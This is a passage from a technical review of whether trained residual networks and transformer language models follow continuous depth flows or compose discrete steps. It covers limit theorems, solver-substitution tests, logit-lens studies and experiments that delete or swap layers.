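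Marion and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear layers. They assume the factor 1/L, a smooth activation function (the nonlinear function inside each layer, such as tanh), and initial weights that vary smoothly with depth, for instance because they are the same in every layer. They also replace ordinary training with gradient flow, an idealized version with infinitely small steps, and limit the size of the gradients. Under these assumptions, after any fixed amount of training, the weights of neighboring layers differ by at most a constant divided by L. The constant doesn't depend on depth, but in the proof it can grow exponentially with training time. If the network is wide enough relative to the number of training examples and the target outputs are small, the limit also holds when training continues forever.

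They then trained convolutional networks with the factor 1/L on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and judged by eye whether the trained weights varied smoothly with depth. The GELU activation used in these results is a smooth approximation of ReLU.

| Activation function | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | same in every layer | 79.9% | yes |
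| GELU | independent | 85.7% | no |
| ReLU | same in every layer | 88.1% | no |
| ReLU | independent | 88.4% | no |

The results agree with the theorem, but they make it harder to apply to networks in use. Only one of these four combinations kept smooth weights, and it was the least accurate, by about 6 to 8 percentage points. The independent initial weights that engineers normally choose led to irregular trained weights with both functions.

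### A flow without smooth weights

A network with irregular weights can still follow a smooth path. Suppose the layers alternate between subtracting a fraction 2/L of the state and doing nothing. Ten layers turn 1 into 0.328 and a hundred turn it into 0.364, approaching the same limit of 0.368 as before. Over a short stretch of depth, only the average update matters, and here that average is −h/L per layer.

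Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves a theorem of this kind for networks that start from independent random weights. Each layer contains M units, such as neurons or attention heads, and adds the sum of their outputs divided by LM. As L grows, a short stretch of depth contains more and more units, whose random differences cancel. The hidden state then tends to the solution of a mean ODE:

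dh/dt = average of φ(h, z) over the weights z found at depth t

where φ(h, z) is the output of a unit with weights z. What has to vary smoothly with depth is the distribution of the weights, so individual weights can jump about. Before training, the average is typically zero and the network passes its input through almost unchanged. Training shifts the distribution and creates the motion.

After a fixed number of training steps, and for a hidden state of fixed dimension, the distance between the network's output and its limit is at most of the order of

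1/L + 1/√(LM)

The first term is the usual error of Euler's method, and the second is sampling error, as in an opinion poll with LM respondents. Both terms shrink as L grows, so even networks with a single unit per layer converge. Chizat fitted the formula to a small experiment and found an error of about 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM), or 0.024 for 100 layers with one unit each and 0.004 for 100 layers with 100 units each.

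The hidden states of the networks with irregular weights in the table could therefore still be close to a mean ODE, and we can't tell whether they are by looking at individual weights. Marion and colleagues took the irregular weights as a sign that these networks do not discretize a neural ODE, which is correct if the ODE's weights have to be smooth functions of depth. The mean ODE also resembles the averaging account that Liu and colleagues prefer for language models, so the weak correlation they found between neighboring updates is not decisive evidence against a flow.

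Later work lets the other dimensions of the network grow too. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) examines the mean ODE as the dimension of the hidden state grows. In *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) let width, depth and the dimensions of the input, output and hidden state grow together, and find that training approaches gradient descent on a mean ODE with normally distributed initial weights.

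With the factor 1/√L, the random walk remains after training, as Zhang and Hayou (2026) show in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*. A step of gradient descent changes each layer's update by an amount of order 1/L, far less than the random part of order 1/√L. But the changes are coordinated across layers, so they add up, while the random parts largely cancel. In the limit, these changes add a drift term, an ordinary velocity, to the stochastic equation. Zhang and Hayou prove that after a fixed number of training steps with limits on gradient size, the output tends to the same value whether width or depth grows first. Their networks are linear, and the main proof uses a single training example.

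*Sliding Networks* (2026) adds that the limit generally depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Under SGD and Muon, the hidden states stay normally distributed as depth and width grow, but under Adam they generally do not. A network's continuous-depth limit therefore depends on the scaling factor, the initial weights and the training method as well as the architecture.

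### Depth limits for transformers

Attention mixes information between tokens, so the continuous-depth limit of a transformer is a system of equations like those for interacting particles, in which the velocity of each token's hidden state depends on the positions of the others.

Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, prove that such a limit exists during training with AdamW, the optimizer that dominates the training of large language models. One difficulty is that the gradients in attention can grow with the cube of the weights, so that errors could multiply out of control. AdamW pulls the weights towards zero at every step, and Gibson and Reisinger show that this keeps them within a fixed range. For L layers with H attention heads each, the error is at most of the order of

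1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) √H)

With 64 layers and 64 heads, the bound's two terms are 0.016 and 0.031, before multiplication by constants that could be large. Halving the larger term through depth alone would require increasing the number of layers to 512. The bound doesn't get worse with longer inputs, and it covers inputs that were not in the training data.

Their transformer has no feed-forward networks and no normalization (a step that rescales the hidden state), and its tokens can attend to later tokens, unlike those in models that generate text from left to right. Gibson and Reisinger also put in the factor 1/L by hand, and they expect that normalization would improve their bounds. The theorem treats the optimizer more realistically than earlier theorems did, but it doesn't cover the language models that people use.

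In *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, Huan and Yuan (2026) study a model block that includes a feed-forward network and restricts attention to earlier tokens, but has a single attention head and no normalization. They take the weights as given and don't follow them through training. They prove that for any sequence of layers with bounded weights, the hidden states differ from a continuous flow by at most a constant times the step size. This holds even if neighboring layers are completely different, because the flow uses one layer's weights throughout that layer's time interval and then switches abruptly to the next layer's.

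### What a limit says about one network

A model in use has a fixed number of layers, L, so the factor 1/L is a matter of notation. Any update can be written as f/L by defining f as L times the update. Sander and colleagues compared a 101-layer image classifier with and without the factor. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.5% in both cases, and accuracy on ImageNet was 77.9% with the factor and 77.8% without it. These results suggest that using the factor doesn't hurt accuracy, but they aren't evidence of a smooth path, since training can compensate for a constant factor with larger weights. A limit theorem describes a family of ever deeper networks, so applying it to one network requires specifying which family that network belongs to.

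The claim that some continuous path passes near the network's hidden states is also uninformative unless someone specifies how smooth the flow has to be and how close the network has to stay to it. Huan and Yuan's flow with abrupt switches exists for any bounded layers. Li and Shi construct flows even for networks without residual connections, and add that infinitely many flows produce the same layer.

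For a fixed depth, the useful part of these theorems is the error bound, and how useful it is depends on the constants. Under the bound by Sander and colleagues, a network with 100 layers and C = 1 stays within 0.009 of its flow if K is 1. If K is 10, the bound is 11, which is useless for hidden states of ordinary size. The real error might still be tiny, because the bound is only an upper limit. Finding out requires measuring the trained network, for example by replacing Euler's method with a different solver or checking how smoothly a language model's hidden states change with depth.

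The correct value for this particular ten-layer network's output is 0.349, while the solution of the differential equation is 0.368. Each approximates the other equally well, so even a very small error would not make the flow the true description and the layers a mere approximation.

A small error doesn't rule out an algorithm with distinct steps either. Suppose a network with L layers has a hidden state of three numbers, a, b and c, with b and c starting at zero. Each layer in the first half adds (2/L)a² to b, and each layer in the second half adds (2/L)b² to c. If a is 3 and there are ten layers, the first five add 1.8 each and bring b to 9, and the last five add 16.2 each and bring c to 81. Every update shrinks like 1/L, and neighboring layers all do the same thing except the two in the middle. In the limit, the state follows a differential equation whose velocity changes once, at t =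 1/2, though a gradual change would also work. The network also carries out a two-step algorithm, squaring its input and then squaring the result. Overwriting b with 4 at the halfway point gives 16 in both the ten-layer network and the differential equation, as it would in the two-step algorithm.

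## Tests of whether a trained network follows a continuous flow

A differential equation has the same solution whichever method one uses to compute it. If a trained network gets its answers by following a continuous flow, replacing its solver with a more accurate one should therefore leave those answers almost unchanged. A network fails this solver-substitution test if the more accurate solver lowers its accuracy on the task.

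Suppose the hidden state is a single number h with velocity −3h, and the network takes one Euler step of length 1. The step turns h into h − 3h = −2h, so an input of 1 ends at −2 and an input of −1 ends at 2. A readout can learn to label negative results "A" and positive results "B", which gives every positive input the label "A". With two steps of length 1/2, each step multiplies the state by −0.5, so an input of 1 ends at 0.25 and gets the label "B". This result is closer to the exact solution, 0.05, which is also positive. But every label is now wrong, because the readout had learned to rely on the sign flip that the single large step introduced.

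A researcher can make the calculation more accurate by taking smaller steps or by changing the method. The midpoint method takes a trial half-step, measures the velocity there and uses that velocity for the whole step. RK4, a widely used Runge-Kutta method, combines four measurements per step. Halving the step size divides the total error by roughly two for Euler's method, four for the midpoint method and sixteen for RK4.

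The test requires a velocity at points between the original steps. A neural ODE provides this because a solver can evaluate its velocity function anywhere. An ordinary residual network has separate weights in each layer and no rule for what lies between them, so researchers have mostly applied the test to models built as differential equations.

### Neural ODEs that depend on their solver

In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) proposed running a trained model with a finer solver and checking whether its accuracy changes. One of their data sets describes a particle that slides with friction over a landscape with three valleys. The model receives the particle's starting position and velocity and predicts which valley it will stop in. Models trained with a step size of 1/256 had smooth paths, and finer solvers did not change their accuracy. Models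 trained with a step size of 1/8 had paths that crossed, and their accuracy fell sharply under finer solvers. The velocity field in these models depends only on the state, not on depth, so two separate paths of the true flow cannot pass through the same point, even at different times. The crossings therefore showed that the computed paths were far from the flow.

Ott and colleagues repeated the experiment on concentric circles, the handwritten digits of MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they tested a model with the solver used in training, its accuracy did not clearly depend on the step size. One therefore can't tell from ordinary test accuracy whether a model is a flow. On every data set they found a critical step size, below which more accurate solvers made no clear difference. The table gives the range in which the critical step size lay, expressed as the number of times the solver evaluates the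 velocity. Euler's method needs one evaluation per step.

| Data set | Evaluations near the threshold | Best accuracy among models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles | 65–129 | 99.2% |
| Particle in three valleys | 33–65 | 79.0% |
| MNIST | 9–16 | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17–33 | 54.7% |

An accuracy of 54.7% on CIFAR-10 is very low compared with the 95.5% that a 101-layer residual network reached in Sander and colleagues' experiments. The models had a single ODE block and a simple classifier, so the result shows that a neural ODE can pass the test, but not that an accurate image classifier can.

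The particle data also show that a model can pass such a test and be a genuine flow, yet follow a different flow from the one that produced its training data. The equation that generated the data pulls every particle towards one of three resting points. The trained velocity had no such points and only pushed the three classes into different regions.

A revised version of *ResNet After All?* (Ott, Katiyar and colleagues, 2020) adds that accuracy can fall even when no paths cross. Its example starts with the four corners of a square, where opposite corners belong to the same class and no straight line separates the classes. The flow carries the points outwards along growing ellipses at increasing speed. Euler's method with steps of about 0.003 moves them to places where a straight line does separate the classes, because small errors add up to a systematic distortion that a classifier can use.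 With steps of about 0.0003, a straight line still can't separate them. No paths cross in either case. A fall in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model depends on its solver, but finding out whether paths cross requires looking at the paths.

Passing the test can also be misleading. If the readout uses only the sign of h, a new solver can change the final state from 2 to 1 without affecting accuracy. Comparing hidden states is therefore a stricter test than comparing accuracy.

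### What a numerical integrator must do

*Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues, 2020) argues that the residual update's resemblance to an Euler step is not enough to show that a network follows a continuous flow. The paper lists three properties that a numerical integrator must have as its step size Δt shrinks. The error of one step must shrink faster than Δt (consistency), the error at the end of the path must go to zero (convergence), and that final error must shrink at the method's known rate.

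One test used small networks trained to predict the motion of a pendulum released at 135° from its lowest point. Each network supplied the velocity for one step of an Euler, midpoint or RK4 solver. At the step size used in training, the Euler and RK4 versions both followed the pendulum closely. Halving the step without retraining made the Euler version much worse, while the RK4 version stayed accurate. The networks trained with midpoint and RK4 also worked in each other's solvers, but moving the Euler-trained network into either one increased its error by orders of magnitude.

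A simpler equation, dh/dt = −h, shows why this happens. Its state shrinks to 0.368 of its value in each unit of time. A network trained on the state only at whole units of time, with one Euler step between them, fits the data perfectly if it learns the velocity −0.632h. This is the average rate of change over the interval, whereas the true velocity at the start is −h. With the learned velocity, two half-steps give (1 − 0.316)² = 0.47 and infinitely small steps give 0.53, so a more accurate solver moves the prediction further from the correct value of 0.368.

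This network fails the solver-substitution test, yet at every step it was trained on, its state lies exactly on the flow of dh/dt = −h. The failure refutes the claim that the network's update, divided by the step size, is the velocity of the flow. It doesn't prove that no flow passes through the hidden states. In the earlier example, where 1 became −2 and −1 became 2, no flow can pass through the states, because a flow on a line can't reverse the order of its inputs. Queiruga and colleagues call the connection between residual networks and continuous systems superficial at best. Their pendulum results support this if the connection means reading each update as a velocity, but they don't rule out other flows.

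The same paper shows that a network can pass the test without losing much accuracy. An image classifier trained with RK4, in three blocks of 32 steps, reached 93.57% on CIFAR-10. Replacing RK4 with Euler's method after training gave 93.55%, and using a different fourth-order method with only six steps per block gave 92.28%. The same architecture trained with Euler's method, which makes it an ordinary residual network, reached 93.84%. The low accuracy in the experiments by Ott's group therefore does not reflect a general limit on flows. The classifier was still a flow only within blocks, because ordinary layers between the blocks changed the size of the image representation.

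### Transformers with continuous depth

*Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (Jemley, 2026) replaces the two middle layers of a six-layer transformer language model with an ODE block that uses the same velocity function at every depth. Jemley trained the model, which has about 30 million parameters, using four Euler steps for the block. A high-precision solver with an adaptive step size produced a path that differed from the Euler path by only 0.068%. Jemley presents this comparison as a test that could falsify the claim of continuity, and takes the small difference as proof that the model learned a continuous velocity.

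The comparison is the right kind of test, but this was an easy case. The block multiplies its velocity by a learned factor, which fell from 0.1 to 0.065 in the first training run. If the velocity were −0.065h, four Euler steps would miss the exact solution by about 0.05%, so a difference of 0.068% is roughly what one would expect from a block that barely changes its input. The language model was also poorly trained. After 500 training steps its loss was 6.45, about that of a uniform guess among 630 tokens. The ODE block has no attention either, the component that distinguishes transformers from other residual networks.

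*Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) converts two working language models, the versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. It treats each attention or feed-forward component as the velocity of its own differential equation, which runs for one unit of time. The original model takes a single Euler step for each component. The converted model takes two midpoint steps instead, so it evaluates each component four times.

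After further pretraining on about 20 billion tokens and fine-tuning on eight scientific tasks, the smaller converted model gave exactly the right answer 17.8% of the time on average, compared with 10.1% for the fine-tuned original. A control that had the same extra pretraining and also used every component four times, but in a plain loop, scored 12.0%. The control is the fairer comparison, so arranging the repeated evaluations as a numerical integration seems to help, at least for this model and these tasks.

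That result is about a new architecture, not the transformers it came from. Fan and colleagues trained a separate model for each solver they compared, so each model could adapt to its own solver, as the neural ODEs with large steps had done. A solver-substitution test would change the solver after training and keep the weights fixed.

The conversion by Fan's group suggests how to run such a test on an ordinary pretrained transformer. One could replace every layer's Euler step with midpoint steps, keep that layer's weights fixed throughout its interval, and compare the loss with that of the unconverted model. Keeping the weights fixed avoids having to invent weights between layers. After making the conversion, and before any further training, Fan's group multiplied the weights of one block at a time by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The loss was usually lowest near a factor of 1, which supports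 keeping the original weights as a starting point but doesn't measure how much the change of solver itself affects the loss. Even a pass would establish only a flow within each component, and the velocity could still jump at every boundary. Fan's group describes its model as piecewise continuous, not as one neural ODE.

### Angles between hidden states

Researchers can also examine ordinary language models without changing their solver. Liu and colleagues did so to decide between three accounts: composition, smooth dynamics, and averaging, in which the errors of many similar layers partly cancel. They came to favor averaging.

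In one test, researchers ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, an open language model with 24 layers, and measured the angle between a token's hidden states before and after each layer. The first and last layers turned the state by almost 90°. The middle layers turned it much less, and 99.6% of tokens fell into a group whose pattern resembled a steady turn of about 26° per layer. The other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

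If every layer added a new level of abstraction, easy tokens should stop changing earlier than hard ones, and almost none did. This counts against composition one layer at a time, but composition could still happen between groups of layers, which the paper illustrates with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The experimenters added noise to the building's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored one hidden state at a time. The prediction recovered when they restored a state at the building's name in an earlier group of layers, or the state at "downtown" in a later group. They used a single prompt, and of the six Pythia models they tried, only the largest predicted the answer well enough for the experiment to be informative. Recovery at many layers also doesn't prove that all those layers compute the same thing, because residual connections carry a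 finished result forward.

The angle between neighboring updates should distinguish smooth dynamics from averaging. On a smooth path this angle approaches zero as layers are added, while unrelated updates in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The angles were typically large in Pythia-410m, and results were similar for other Pythia models and the Qwen-2.5 and OPT families. Liu and colleagues considered this inconclusive because they had no measurement from a network known to approximate a smooth path.

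In one experiment, small residual networks with 6 to 48 layers (the students) were trained to imitate a 128-layer network (the teacher). In some runs all the teacher's layers had the same weights, which gave it a smooth path. In others its layers had independent random weights, and its path resembled a random walk. Updates from neighboring layers were almost perpendicular in the students of the random teachers. In the students of the smooth teachers, the angles between updates were smaller but still far from zero, perhaps because of limited training or symmetries in the network. A large angle is therefore weaker evidence against smooth dynamics than it first appears.

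### How loss falls with depth

The stronger evidence comes from how much a model improves as layers are added. If the depth-limited part of the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ^α, where ℓ is the number of layers, each account predicts a value of α.

Under averaging, each layer contributes an error of about 1/ℓ to the final state. Independent errors add up like a random walk, so ℓ of them give a total error of about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. The loss grows with the square of the error near its minimum, so this part of the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ (α = 1) and halves when the depth doubles.

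Under smooth dynamics, each Euler step in a network of depth ℓ has an error of about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they add up to √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ^1.5, and squaring gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³, so the loss exponent α is 3. If all the errors point the same way, they add up to 1/ℓ and α is 2. In experiments on small networks with smooth teachers, the fitted α was close to 1 early in training and approached 3 by the end. With random teachers, it stayed near 1.

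For language models, Liu and colleagues used 203 published results from the Chinchilla study, in which researchers trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the loss as a sum of one term each for width, depth, and amount of data, plus a constant. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3. When they excluded the first and last layers from the depth count, because these layers behave differently, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2. An exponent of 3 is six standard errors above the first estimate, and an exponent of 2 is nearly three standard errors above it.

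The estimate depends on the formula, which was not derived from first principles. The formula predicted held-out results to within about 0.4%, but a good overall fit doesn't guarantee that it divides the loss correctly. In the Chinchilla models, depth grows roughly as the 0.67th power of width, so most of the deeper models were also wider, which makes the effects of depth and width harder to separate. The fit also excludes the 40 results with the highest loss, though the exponent changed little when more were excluded.

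Unfinished training is a more serious alternative explanation. When the smooth teacher's output distributions were sharply peaked, the students learned so slowly that their exponent was still well below 3 when the experiment ended, and at the sharpest settings it was about 1. Language models also learn many sharply peaked distributions, because the next token is often nearly certain. The paper sets this explanation aside because it is about the loss after training has converged, but the Chinchilla fit doesn't establish that those models had converged in the relevant sense.

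In another experiment in the paper, the students had two-stage layers modeled on the midpoint method. The exponent rose from about 3 to about 4 with a smooth teacher but stayed at about 1 with a random teacher. Researchers could run a similar test on language models by training ordinary and two-stage versions at several depths and comparing the exponents. A clearly higher exponent in the two-stage models would support smooth dynamics. If the exponent stayed at 1 even after much longer training, unfinished training would be a less plausible explanation.

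### Small updates without a smooth flow

A network can make small updates without following a smooth flow. Twenty-two turns of 26° in the same plane add up to 572°, more than one and a half rotations. If each turn instead goes in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the state ends about 84° from where it began. The updates are equally small in both cases, so measuring their size can't distinguish the two cases.

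Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured how layers of Pythia models stretch small disturbances to the hidden state. Over training, each layer came to stretch them more, while the directions that consecutive layers stretched became less aligned. If the hidden state followed a smooth path, neighboring layers should act almost identically, so training appears to move these models away from a smooth path.

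The weak correlation between updates and the low depth exponent make it unlikely that these language models are Euler approximations of a flow whose velocity varies smoothly from layer to layer. They don't exclude Chizat's mean ODE, which only requires the distribution of weights to vary smoothly. In his error formula, the sampling error falls as 1/√L with depth L. Squaring it gives a loss proportional to 1/L, the same exponent that averaging predicts.

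Adding up the updates of several neighboring layers could test the remaining possibility, a mean flow that changes direction slowly. Suppose every update is the sum of a shared drift of length 1 and independent noise of length 3. Neighboring updates then differ in direction by about 84°, close to the 90° expected of uncorrelated updates. Over eight layers the drift adds up to 8 but the noise only to about 8.5, so the totals for two neighboring groups of eight layers differ in direction by about 62°. If the angle between groups stayed near 90° however many layers they contained, that would rule out a slowly changing mean flow too.

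## Refinement and composition across the layers of trained networks

A network can refine an estimate without following a smooth flow, because the steps between estimates can be large or jagged. Researchers therefore test for refinement and composition separately from smoothness, by removing, repeating or rearranging layers and measuring how much worse the output gets.

### What removing and swapping steps should do

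Leaving out one of three steps of Newton's method for the square root of 2 changes the answer only from 1.414216 to 1.41667, and swapping two steps changes nothing because they are identical. The logarithm method is more fragile. It gives 2 if the halving is left out, and 1 if the halving comes before the logarithm, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. So if a network's layers refine an answer, removing layers should reduce accuracy gradually, and reordering them should have little effect. If the layers compose, their order should matter, and losing an intermediate result should ruin any answer that depends on it.

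Both predictions have exceptions. A refining process can depend on order if coarse corrections have to come before fine ones. A composing network can still work without a layer if another layer computes the same intermediate result. Swapping two neighboring layers harms it only if one of them uses the other's output.

### Image classifiers

Greff and colleagues based their refinement view partly on an experiment by Andreas Veit and co-authors, who shuffled the layers of a trained 110-layer residual network. The error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling, and many of the new orders reduced accuracy only slightly. Veit's group shuffled layers only within stages, so the experiment doesn't test whether the order of the stages matters.

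To test the view, Greff's group ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer classifier and compared each feature's value after every block of layers with the value it converges on. In the first three of the four stages, the average difference was close to zero, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows a feature's true value. If the value at the end of the stage is used instead, a random walk passes the same test, even though its steps don't improve an estimate of anything. A walk of 16 independent steps of length 1 is typically 4 away from its end point at the start, 2 away with four steps left and 1 away with one step left.

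Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, used a standard from outside the network, the loss on the correct label. If a layer's update F(h) is small, then

loss(h + F(h)) ≈ loss(h) + F(h) · ∂loss/∂h

so the layer improves the prediction when its update points against the gradient. In their image classifiers it did so on average in every block. In the last block of ResNet-110, a 110-layer classifier, the cosine of the angle between update and gradient was about −0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 96°. Most of the update therefore went sideways, though chance alone would typically give a cosine of only about 0.016 in either direction, since the hidden state there consists of 4,096 numbers.

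Jastrzębski's group also ran the last block for 20 extra steps. The activations exploded until they scaled down the block's output. After that, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five images out of a test set of 10,000. The loss on test images got worse. A procedure like Newton's method would have needed no scaling and would have settled on its answer, so the block refines only in a limited sense. The group also found that the effect of removing a block depended on its depth. In a network whose hidden state kept the same size throughout, removing the first block was catastrophic, but removing most later blocks had minimal effect.

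### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

A language model normalizes its final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same operation to the hidden state at an earlier layer:

LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm[h(l)] W_U

This amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approach the final one fairly steadily, so the model appears to be improving a guess. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method is unreliable for other models. At more than half of the layers in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often just the input token.

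Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates the hidden state with a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A_l h(l) + b_l)

Training adjusts A_l and b_l for each layer to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. The tuned lens predicts text much better than the logit lens and has far less bias towards particular tokens.

Because the readout is trained, even pure composition can look like refinement. The network that squares a to get b and then squares b to get c keeps all three values in its hidden state. For inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best readout of the form "weighted sum plus constant" predicts c with a typical error of 40.6 before the first squaring, 6.7 after it, and zero after the second. The predictions converge on c, although the network contains no estimate of c until the second squaring.

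The logit lens can also mislead because it turns every hidden state into a prediction of the next token. The carried 1 in an addition is an intermediate result rather than a candidate for the next token, so a layer that computes it may seem to do nothing until a later layer uses it.

Belrose's group tested whether the tuned lens reads information the model uses. They removed the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens, and this tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output. But the model might use that information to compute the answer without it being an early version of the answer.

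### The two halves of Llama 3.1

Csordás and colleagues combined the logit lens with interventions on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. They ran a prompt normally and again with one layer skipped, then measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed. They also skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later ones, to test whether later tokens reuse what the layer computed.

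The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on one another, and all but a few near the top had almost no effect on later tokens. For the current token, skipping a late layer changed the prediction about as much as skipping an early one. The logit lens began to converge on the final prediction at about the depth where these late layers begin. These results are consistent with each late layer adjusting the current prediction.

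Their finding that harder problems don't shift the work to later layers rests partly on a depth score

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l. They calculated it for mathematics problems of different difficulty and for questions that required the model to chain together different numbers of facts. They also replaced one token's hidden state with an uninformative average at each layer in turn, to find out how long the model needs that token. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model calculated from left to right, it should need the later numbers for longer.

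This is good evidence against an algorithm that performs one step after another across the whole depth of the model, but weaker evidence against composition in general, because a network can combine results in pairs. A chain of ten family relations then shrinks to five, three, two and finally one, which takes four rounds rather than the nine needed to combine them one at a time. A chain of two takes one round. The longer chain therefore needs only three more rounds, which could fit into the first half of a deep model, and an average over layers could easily miss them.

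Csordás's group also trained linear maps from the hidden states of a 28-layer Qwen 2.5 model to those of a 48-layer one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the group concluded that the deeper model performs the same computation in smaller steps. That conclusion rests on one pair of models. It also doesn't exclude composition, because an algorithm would produce the same match if each of its steps took more layers in the deeper model.

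Other models behaved differently. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently until around layer 40, where the model began to combine information across tokens. Small transformers that the group trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for deeper calculations, but fine-tuning a Llama model on arithmetic had only a marginal effect. The architecture therefore allows a model to use more layers for harder problems, but whether a model does so seems to depend on its training.

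### Model size, reasoning training and difficulty

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, December 2025) quantifies the boundary between the two phases as the effective depth. One definition is the layer at which updates, on average, stop opposing the current hidden state and start reinforcing it. Two others compare the logit lens prediction at each layer with the model's final prediction. The first is the layer where the gap between them falls below half its maximum, and the second is the layer where they share more than 30% of their top five tokens.

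They compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on long written-out reasoning. The table shows the effective depth, by the first definition, as a share of all layers. The value for the original model is before the slash, and the value for the reasoning-trained model is after it. HellaSwag tests everyday sentence completion, GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and AIME24 tests contest mathematics.

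| Parameters | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| 7 billion | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| 14 billion | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| 32 billion | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

Reasoning training made no consistent difference, so these models probably reason better because of the text they write before answering. Hu's group also concluded that neither model size nor task difficulty matters much. The 14-billion-parameter models are a partial exception, since in all three versions tested the border lay three to five layers deeper for mathematics than for sentence completion. The shift is small, and the smaller models don't show it consistently.

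The position of the border depends heavily on the definition. For the original 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it is at layer 46 of 64 by the first definition and at layers 57 and 59 by the other two. Hu's group acknowledges that the measures are somewhat unstable. For the smallest reasoning-trained model, the border by one logit-lens measure is at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Csordás's group pointed out that the first definition can also fail to detect new features. An update that reinforces an old feature and adds an equally large new one has a cosine of 0.71 with the old feature, so it looks like refinement.

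The border can also vary with the task. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) measured effective depth while models planned sequences of actions. In Minimax-M2, the border by the first definition ranged from 26% to 47% of the way through the network, depending on the kind of task. By the logit-lens measures, it stayed at 89% or later.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree with the claim that difficulty doesn't matter. They tested models on short stories that state a chain of family relations and end just before the word that names the relation between two people. Longer chains are harder, but the answer is always a single token. In several of the larger pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference.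 Curth's group suspects that earlier studies missed the effect because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely.

The effect was clearer after Curth's group fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. Accuracy on longer chains then rose at later layers, especially in the larger models. These models did worse on chains longer than any in training, as one would expect if they worked through the chain layer by layer and ran out of layers. They also lost their general ability to model language. Models with only their attention weights fine-tuned kept that ability and handled longer chains, but under the logit lens their answers appeared no later in the layers for harder stories than for easier ones.

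Using more layers for harder problems doesn't by itself prove composition, because Newton's method also needs more steps from a worse starting point. Curth's group found stronger evidence by changing one relation in a story and then restoring the original hidden state at one token and layer. In the fine-tuned models, information about early relations passed through later names and relations in the story before the model processed the question. We would expect this if the models combined relations as they processed the story, but it doesn't show that they stored the combined relation.

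The late layers didn't always improve the answer either. In almost all the pretrained models, the total probability of family words dipped in the last layers. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-relation stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the output, perhaps partly because the prompts weren't in its expected format.

If depth serves composition, deeper models should also be better at combining familiar parts in new ways. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), using models with equal numbers of parameters but different depths. One task required the models to interpret "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when training had shown it only as a subject. Deeper models did better than shallower ones, even when both predicted ordinary text equally well. But on this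 task the benefit leveled off after four to six layers, and even the deepest models failed on new sentence structures. The results fit useful composition in a few layers better than composition throughout the network.

### Skipping and swapping layers in language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions, which suggests that a layer's contribution matters more than its exact position.

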